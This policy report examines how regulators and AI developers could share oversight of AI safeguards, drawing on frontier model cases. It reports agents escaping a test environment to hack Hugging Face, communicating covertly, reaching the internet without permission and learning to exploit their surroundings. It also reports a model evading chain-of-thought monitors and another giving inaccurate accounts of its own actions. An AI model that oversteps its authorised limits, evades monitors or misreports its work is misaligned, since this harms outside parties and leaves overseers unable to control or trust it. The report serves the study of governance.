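# Stricter oversight of AI safeguards: how regulators and technology companies could share the work

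## What is an AI safeguard, and what does overseeing one involve?

An AI safeguard is a measure that keeps an artificial intelligence system from causing harm. Some safeguards are part of the system, such as training a chatbot to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks. Others surround it, such as filters on what users type, limits on who may use the system, and locks on the computers that hold it. Safeguards matter most for frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time, because a skill that helps a programmer or a biologist can also help someone who wants to cause harm.

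Developers, the companies that train AI models, design and run nearly all safeguards. Overseeing a safeguard means setting a standard for it, checking whether it meets the standard, and acting if it does not. A company can do this work on its own products, a government can do it, or the two can share it, though how they should share it is in dispute.

In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued for government licensing of powerful models. That same year, the European Union reworked its draft AI Act to cover generative AI, and governments met in Britain for a first AI safety summit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, describes what followed in the United States. The federal government turned against regulation in 2025, while California and New York passed their own laws. In April 2026 the developer Anthropic restricted the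 release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software flaws by itself. The White House briefly considered reviewing such models before release, but in June it settled for a voluntary scheme.

### The safeguards around a chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to find an unknown flaw in a popular web browser and write code that uses the flaw to take over other people's computers. Several safeguards are meant to keep the user from getting a useful answer.

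The first safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining harmful requests until it usually declines them. Users try to get round this with jailbreaks, wordings or tricks that draw out an answer the model would otherwise withhold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an account of the safeguards on its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the company's own figures. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker can try many times.

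Filters are a separate layer of safeguards. They are classifiers, programs that sort text into harmless and suspect, and they can block a request before it reaches the model or an answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which check the model's internal computations for signs of cyber abuse.

The user may now split the task into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several conversations. Account monitoring deals with this by looking at what one customer does over time. OpenAI examines activity both live and afterwards, and it makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk.

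Yet the same request could come from the browser's own security staff, who need to find the flaw before criminals do, and the text alone may not show who is asking. Developers usually respond by restricting access. OpenAI opened Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

All of these layers except refusal training work only if the user reaches the model through the developer's own service. A thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its output, can run it elsewhere with no filter and no account, so securing the model is also a safeguard. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists encryption of checkpoints, the copies saved during training, and stricter isolation of the systems that hold the model. Anyone can run an open-weight model outside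 the developer's service from the day the developer publishes its weights. The developer can still keep dangerous material out of the training data. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that such filtering worked well on open-weight protein models but that further training by a user might undo it.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. These safeguards can also obstruct legitimate work. OpenAI warned customers that its safeguards on Astra might slow or stop such work, including work on cyber defence, and expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. If a standard counted only blocked attacks, a developer could score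 well by blocking every request, including legitimate ones.

### What changes with an agent

The British institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described AI agents as systems that can make longer-term plans, operate semi-autonomously and use tools such as web browsers and databases. When a chatbot fails to refuse a request, a person still has to act on the dangerous text it produces, whereas an agent can carry out the steps itself.

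An AI model can also do harm that nobody asked for. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. OpenAI now plans for severe cyber harm both from malicious users and from a model that takes unauthorised actions without any malicious user. Filters that look for bad requests are a poor defence against the second, since the request may be legitimate.

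Safeguards for agents limit what the system can reach and watch what it does. In October 2026 three US agencies, among them the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include:

- giving the agent only the permissions that its task requires
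- letting it contact only the network addresses on an approved list, through a gateway that staff monitor
- building ways to block, contain or shut down its activity quickly
- assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit whatever gaps remain.

Some of these controls belong to the deployer, the organisation that uses a model in a product or service. For example, OpenAI lets business customers restrict Astra to approved websites and desktop applications, and manage what it uploads and downloads.

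Monitoring an agent covers its reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI runs classifiers over Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces as it works. The classifiers automatically stop activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did, and that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where staff pushed it to do so.

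### Capability and safeguard, release and internal use

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a model can do if nothing prevents it. A safeguard limits how much of that capability anyone can use. Twelve developers had published their own safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In these frameworks, companies promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given capability threshold.

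A model can have highly dangerous capabilities and still be acceptable to release, provided that its safeguards hold, so an overseer needs to measure both the capabilities and the safeguards. OpenAI's Astra is an example. A model meets OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI judged that Astra met the threshold, partly because it had broken out of a hardened browser and run commands on the computer underneath. The company's published benchmark results describe Astra with Daybreak Blue access, but ordinary subscribers get a product with tighter limits.

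Developers release a model in stages. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside software developers to follow within days. Before release, the developer uses the model itself, which is called internal deployment, and many of the safeguards on a public product may be absent at that stage. OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which suggests that the test ran without them. After the break-in, OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks. It now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model stays within its instructions and limits, before staff may use it. A rule that applied only from the day of release would not have covered any of this internal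 activity. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside checks should cover the whole company, because harm can arise from a model that never reaches a customer.

### The six tasks of oversight

Oversight involves six tasks: writing the standard, testing the system, checking the company's claims, deciding on release, handling incidents, and paying for all of it. One body can do all six, and OpenAI nearly did in the case of Astra.

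The standard sets out what is good enough. It may be a number, such as the share of known jailbreaks the model must refuse, or a procedure, such as an evaluation before any internal use. For Astra, the standard was OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework, which required the company to satisfy itself that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". How strict that requirement is depends largely on who interprets it.

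Testing means running the model and attacking its safeguards to see which fail. The results can depend on who tests and how. OpenAI built "honeypot" tests, in which an agent with a very hard task has the chance to break into surrounding systems instead of solving it. With the cyber safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. On 28 September 2026, however, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others later install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The set-ups differed and both results may well be right, but someone with only the company's figures would have thought Astra better behaved than its predecessors in every respect. Companies may also be unable to run some tests themselves. When it founded the institute, the UK government argued that only governments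 can run national security evaluations, because these require very sensitive knowledge.

Checking the company's claims relies more on records and people than on testing the model. A tester can establish that a filter blocks a given request, but it takes logs, internal documents and interviews with staff to find out whether the filter was switched on for every customer, or whether the company left an awkward result out of its report. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of work frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts with secure access to non-public information verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against a standard.

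Someone must then decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which functions. OpenAI made that decision for Astra. The decision-maker may also need to withdraw a model or halt its training.

Incidents need a definition before anyone can report them. The October practices define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator. Actions induced by an attacker, for instance through instructions hidden in a web page, do not count. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a workshop at NIST, distinguishes incident reporting, a formal notice to a designated authority, from information sharing, the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers and governments. Testing can also cause incidents, as UK AISI disclosed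 in 2026 when agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

An auditor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that reduce this dependence. Public funding avoids the problem, but governments may not provide enough of it.

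### Who the main bodies are

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the models and run most of the safeguards.
- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, evaluates models and helps industry to develop voluntary standards. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* page includes no power of enforcement.
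- UK AISI tests capabilities and safeguards, and according to the UK government its findings inform both public policy and companies' decisions on deployment.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.
- State regulators in the United States, including attorneys general, enforce state laws such as California's S.B. 53.
- Outside evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models or examine company practices, usually under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

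The public bodies have very different resources. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI's budget was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It also reported that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

### Self-regulation, co-regulation and direct regulation

Under self-regulation, companies set their own rules and police themselves. Under co-regulation, companies write some of the rules or do some of the checking, while a public authority approves and supervises this work and can enforce the rules. Under direct government regulation, the authority writes and enforces the rules itself. The table shows who typically does each task.

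| Task | Self-regulation | Co-regulation | Direct government regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the standard | The company or an industry group | Companies or a standards body draft, and the authority approves | The authority |
| Testing the system | The company, or testers it chooses | The company or accredited testers, under the authority's supervision | The authority, or the company under rules the authority sets |
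| Checking claims | The company, or an auditor it can dismiss | Auditors whom the authority can disqualify | Government inspectors |
| Deciding on release | The company | The company, with a power for the authority to step in | The authority under a licensing rule; otherwise the company, within the authority's rules |
| Handling incidents | The company, which chooses what to disclose | The company, with a duty to report | The authority investigates and can order changes |
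| Paying | The company | Mostly the company, with public money or fees for the supervisor | Taxes, or fees from industry |

The White House accord of September 2026 is self-regulation, although it includes outside audits. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), six companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an external firm and reviews by their boards, and President Trump called the standards "morally binding". The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, and they face no penalty for ignoring their auditors.

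Brundage and colleagues propose a system closer to co-regulation, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would write standards for audit firms and could withdraw their accreditation. The government would give final approval to the standards. American car safety is nearer to direct regulation. A federal agency sets national standards and crash-tests cars with dummies, though carmakers don't need a licence to sell a new model.

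Real arrangements often combine features from different columns. California's law requires developers to write and publish a safety framework but lets them decide most of its content. Similarly, under a licensing rule, a public authority could decide whether to allow a release by applying a standard that industry had drafted.

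## What do companies' own safety frameworks promise, and have they kept to them?

Developers make most of their promises about safeguards in their safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, judges whether it has complied, and can revise the text when it chooses. Laws in Europe and California now refer to these documents, so the frameworks' wording matters to regulators as well.

### How a framework works

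OpenAI applied OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) to GPT-6 Astra. Other developers use different names and levels, but the steps are broadly similar.

OpenAI starts by limiting the risks it tracks to three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. An area qualifies only if there is a plausible and measurable way it could lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These conditions exclude many risks, including political manipulation, which OpenAI handles through other policies.

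OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each area. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives meaningful help to someone with only a basic technical background in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to laboratory tools and complete the whole process without human involvement.

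Staff then test what a determined attacker could get out of the model, using a version that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available. They treat the result as a lower bound, since users may later find better methods. If the automated tests leave doubt, the company can order slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which considers the test scores but is not bound by them when it decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

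If a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI staff list the ways the related harm could occur and choose safeguards against each. They also decide how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. Models at the High threshold need sufficient safeguards before release, and those at the Critical threshold also need them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release them.

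The advisory group recommends whether to go ahead, OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees that decision. The framework gives regulators and outside experts no vote. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results and its reasons, though it may redact them to protect safety or intellectual property. It promises outside testing only where such testing is available and OpenAI thinks the release warrants it.

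*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted when the 2025 version came out, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company. However, it says the sections on safeguards generally do not state how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, and it concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

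### From the White House pledges to the Paris call

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary pledges at the White House. They promised, among other things, to have internal and outside experts test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Nine more companies joined later. None of the 16 faced a penalty for falling short.

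Wang and colleagues used public disclosures to score the sixteen companies on these pledges in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for securing model weights was only 17 per cent. That figure may partly reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons to say little about their security, but it means the public could not confirm that companies had kept this pledge.

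At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By METR's count, twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025, so at least four of the sixteen had still not done so ten months after the deadline.

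The latest step is the Paris call of 9 November 2026, agreed at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Cohere. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but no longer listed Sakana AI, one of the ten companies.

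The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken part in the discussions. Google and Meta had signed the earlier pledges in 2023 and at Seoul, so the Paris Call covers fewer of the largest developers than those pledges did.

Its content is more demanding in some respects. Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. That promise has little effect in countries where no such standards exist. The commitment to support independent evaluation applies only "where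 appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves room for a developer to decline.

The call sets no shared limits on risk, and Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it lacked enforcement power. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, wrote that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how well they could work without the United States and China.

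### How good are the frameworks?

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that was among the civil society supporters of the Paris call. The researchers scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

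Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown risks, and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
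| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting how much risk is acceptable, and measuring it | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Choosing safeguards and checking that they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 18% | 54% |

A company that copied its competitors' best practices would score three times the median. That ceiling is more informative than the raw scores, which Stelling and colleagues accept may naturally be low in a young field. AI has had only a few years to develop its methods, compared with decades for nuclear power. The gap between the median and the ceiling is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from other industries without waiting for new science. Even so, seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was also zero.

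The frameworks are weakest in the parts an outside overseer would need most. All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most said they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, or would take them "as appropriate". A regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken such a promise. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies to account.

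The study's scores measure whether a commitment appears on paper, not how carefully a company tests or whether it follows its framework. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the study. A different benchmark could produce different scores, but wording such as "may consider" would probably still not count as a firm promise.

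Other scorecards cover more than the documents. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, used 33 indicators across six areas of company practice. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

### GPT-6 Astra: a framework under pressure

A useful test of whether a company follows its framework is a case in which doing so is expensive, and OpenAI faced one in August 2026. It had treated some models as High in cybersecurity since February, but none had reached Critical. On the night of 6 August, it concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

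OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company stopped internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and evaluation. It also said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model's capabilities.

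At the time, OpenAI was still dealing with its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave both events as reasons for slowing down. The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold, and a significant number of other Astra tasks remained stopped while staff moved them to more secure systems.

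According to the same post, the new monitoring runs activation classifiers at every step of the model's output and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored work. It also acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools.

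OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but staff worried that the answers might have been in its training data, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate assessment by experts, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

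In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for a restricted release. The framework requires staff to set a level that each safeguard must reach. The announcement gives Astra's refusal rate on jailbreak tests, but not the rate OpenAI would have considered too low.

It is hard to establish whether OpenAI kept to its framework, despite the amount of published detail. For a model at the Critical cyber level, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI halted some development of Astra and continued the rest under tighter controls. Whether that complied depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began with the formal designation on 1 September, OpenAI had a good case that it had already specified the necessary safeguards. The case is weaker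 if it began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the Critical level, because the company was still putting its new security requirements into effect on 18 August. The framework calls for additional safeguards on models that the company forecasts will reach Critical, but it does not clearly extend the halt to them, and OpenAI itself decides how to interpret it.

There is also a smaller discrepancy. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, though it did not promise to. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. The company was therefore applying rules to Astra that it had already said needed to go further.

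The framework affected what OpenAI did. The company delayed parts of Astra's development, accepted significant costs, published its reasons and released a restricted product. How much of this the framework caused is uncertain, because the Hugging Face break-in would have given OpenAI strong reasons to tighten its security anyway.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a company stops itself

Four weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done, as quoted by Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

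Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives more detail on the tests, drawing on a Wall Street Journal report. The model sometimes continued projects without asking permission, used external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. It was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which was an improvement. OpenAI had to weigh that persistence, which customers want from an agent, against the risk that the agent would continue when it should have stopped.

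This is good evidence that a developer can put safety ahead of a planned launch without a legal order. It is weaker evidence that safety frameworks constrain developers. OpenAI's framework lists obedience to instructions among the things that can make a misaligned model safe enough, but it sets no measurable standard for staying within scope. GPT-6.1 Astra missed a standard that the company had set and applied internally. If OpenAI had decided that the model was just good enough, outsiders would have had little basis for objecting. The company also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which probably made the decision easier than withholding its only leading model would have been.

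OpenAI has since relied less on capability thresholds to describe its approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is organised by stage: containing models in isolated environments during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely in internal use, and protecting against both misuse and misalignment after release.

### Anthropic and the promise to pause

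Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers followed with their own frameworks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, and that Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not meet them. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures.

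Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause therefore remains possible but depends on what other companies are doing. Anthropic now relies more on publishing its safety plans and risk assessments instead.

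The company's main reason is that if one developer stops while its rivals continue, a rival that may be less careful will still develop the dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) also said that the new version came out of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that the new measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

The argument about competition has some merit, and OpenAI's exit clause rests on a similar one. But Stelling and colleagues had pointed out two months earlier that when companies measure their own risk against that of their competitors, they can all lower their standards together. They had given their highest score to Anthropic's framework, which the company then replaced.

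*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside Anthropic, adds that the policy had always allowed revision and had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

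Critics replied that the impression was no accident. One commenter on the copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and had invited him to hold the company to it. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the older versions with achievements including stronger safeguards at Anthropic and the adoption of similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But he thought the company had now largely given up hard commitments and would release models whenever it persuaded itself that the benefits outweighed the risks.

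Anthropic made the change openly, using a right to revise that it had reserved from the start. That is better than breaking the commitment in secret, but it doesn't much help anyone who had relied on the company to stop.

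## What are the arguments for and against mandatory safety standards?

A mandatory standard is one that developers must meet by law, whoever drafted it. Anthropic was free to drop its promise to pause because the promise was voluntary. A developer that wanted weaker safeguards than a mandatory standard required would have to break the law or persuade the authority to change the standard.

In the United States, campaigners and the federal government disagree about whether safety standards should be mandatory. On 16 September 2026, twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), wrote to the leaders of the Senate to ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards set by the government rather than the companies. President Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia,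 Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### The case for a mandate

The economic case for mandatory standards has three premises: harm from a failed safeguard falls largely on outsiders, buyers and officials cannot see how good a safeguard is, and companies that take more care are at a competitive disadvantage.

A developer collects the revenue from its model, but if a criminal uses the model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the damage. Economists call this an externality. When the developer decides how much to spend on safeguards, it has much less reason to count that damage than damage to its own business.

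Customers could correct some of this if they preferred safer models and could recognise them. They can compare two models on price and speed in an afternoon, but comparing how well each would resist a determined attacker is much harder. Much of the evidence, such as logs and internal test results, stays inside the company. The organisations that wrote to the Senate argued that lawmakers know no more than the public about what the models can do or whether companies keep their own commitments. Nat Purser, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that more powerful models are also harder to oversee. Buyers who cannot judge the quality of a safeguard are unlikely to pay more for it, so a careful developer may not recover its cost.

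### Two companies and one safeguard

Competition can make this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies A and B each earn 10 units if both use a costly safeguard. A company that skips the safeguard saves money and releases its product sooner, which gains it 1 unit whatever its rival does and costs the rival 2 units in lost sales. The table shows what each company would earn.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips the safeguard |
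|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 8, B earns 11 |
| A skips the safeguard | A earns 11, B earns 8 | A earns 9, B earns 9 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A earns 11 by skipping it and 10 by keeping it. If B skips it, A earns 9 by skipping it and 8 by keeping it. A therefore earns more by skipping the safeguard whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both skip it and earn 9 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept it. The table does not include any harm to outsiders, which would add to this loss.

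Now suppose a regulator detects 30 per cent of breaches and fines a company 5 units when it is caught skipping the safeguard. Skipping then costs the company 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units in fines on average but gains it only 1 unit. The company loses 0.5 on average, so it does better to keep the safeguard, whatever its rival does. Both companies end up with 10, so a company that already wanted to be careful may welcome the rule.

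The fine deters companies only if the chance of detection multiplied by the fine exceeds the gain from skipping. With a fine of 5 and a gain of 1, the regulator must detect more than 20 per cent of breaches. At 10 per cent, the fine costs only 0.5 on average and both companies go back to skipping. The regulator could raise the fine above 10, but a company cannot pay more than it has. The gain may also be larger. If an early release were worth 3 units, a fine of 5 would fail even if the regulator detected half of all breaches.

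A regulator therefore needs a way to find breaches as well as the power to punish them, but it too has difficulty seeing safeguards from outside. This is one reason the letter to the Senate asks for mandatory, independent audits alongside the standards.

The example also assumes that a company always takes the extra unit, but OpenAI paused some of its training in August and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, in both cases without a legal order. Concern for its reputation, staff or legal position can make a company more careful than the table predicts. Supporters of a mandate doubt that such concerns are a reliable check. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own safety commitments, or worked around them, in the past two years.

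### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when some of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report OpenAI published the following month. The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also reached a customer of another company, Modal Labs, and a user's account on a service OpenAI did not name. OpenAI says the agents were trying to complete the tests.

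In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release.

The Hugging Face case supports the premise about outsiders, since the companies and users affected had no part in the test. But OpenAI was also a victim. Its agents broke into the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. OpenAI therefore had its own strong interest in preventing the incident, but did not prevent it.

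The strongest evidence concerns how little outsiders can see. Around the end of May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating through an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about similar activity, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face could not have known about either warning. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

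Even the outside investigation was limited. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to analyse only the events of 7 to 13 July. Both warnings came earlier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigations of such incidents. METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

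The Axios account gives less support to the premise about competition. It describes missed warnings and a poor decision by staff, not a company choosing to skip a safeguard to get ahead. Commercial pressure may have made staff reluctant to stop a test, but the account does not establish this. A fine gives a company a reason to be more careful in general, but it deters mistakes less directly than deliberate choices.

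Whether a mandatory standard would have prevented the break-in depends on what it required.

| Possible requirement | Likely effect on the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| Safeguards and tests before public release | Little or none. The agents were under test inside OpenAI, and the model mainly responsible was for internal use only. |
| The same safeguards in internal tests as in public products | Substantial, if staff or an automatic system acted on the alarm. |
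| A duty to stop a test when agents reach the internet without permission | Probably enough to prevent it, if staff had followed the rule in May or June. |
| A duty to report early warnings to a public authority | Uncertain. The authority would have needed the staff and the power to respond within weeks. |
| A ban on training that rewards agents for getting round limits | Uncertain, because OpenAI had done this inadvertently. |

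The judgement on internal tests relies partly on OpenAI's own view. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) concludes that the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Detection alone would not have been enough, because staff had already let the evaluation continue after the alarm on 27 June.

Training is the hardest part to regulate. During one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their normal tools were missing or broken, and some received rewards for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considers the intrusion a failure of alignment as much as of security. A standard can require a locked test environment, and an inspector can confirm that it is locked, but it is less clear how an inspector would check that training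 had not taught a model to look for ways out.

Anthropic's and Meta's breaches also happened during testing, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late for them. Handing all testing to governments would not remove the danger either, since UK AISI has had a similar incident in one of its own evaluations.

### Is it too early for fixed rules?

One objection to a mandate is that the science of AI safety is too immature to write into law. OpenAI and UK AISI got different results when they tested GPT-6 Astra for unsanctioned attacks. A legal limit on such behaviour would have to specify which test counts, and developers might then train their models to pass that test. Supporters of a mandate accept part of this objection. Americans for Responsible Innovation acknowledges that a private market in independent safety checks does not yet exist, and wants the government to do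 the checking at first.

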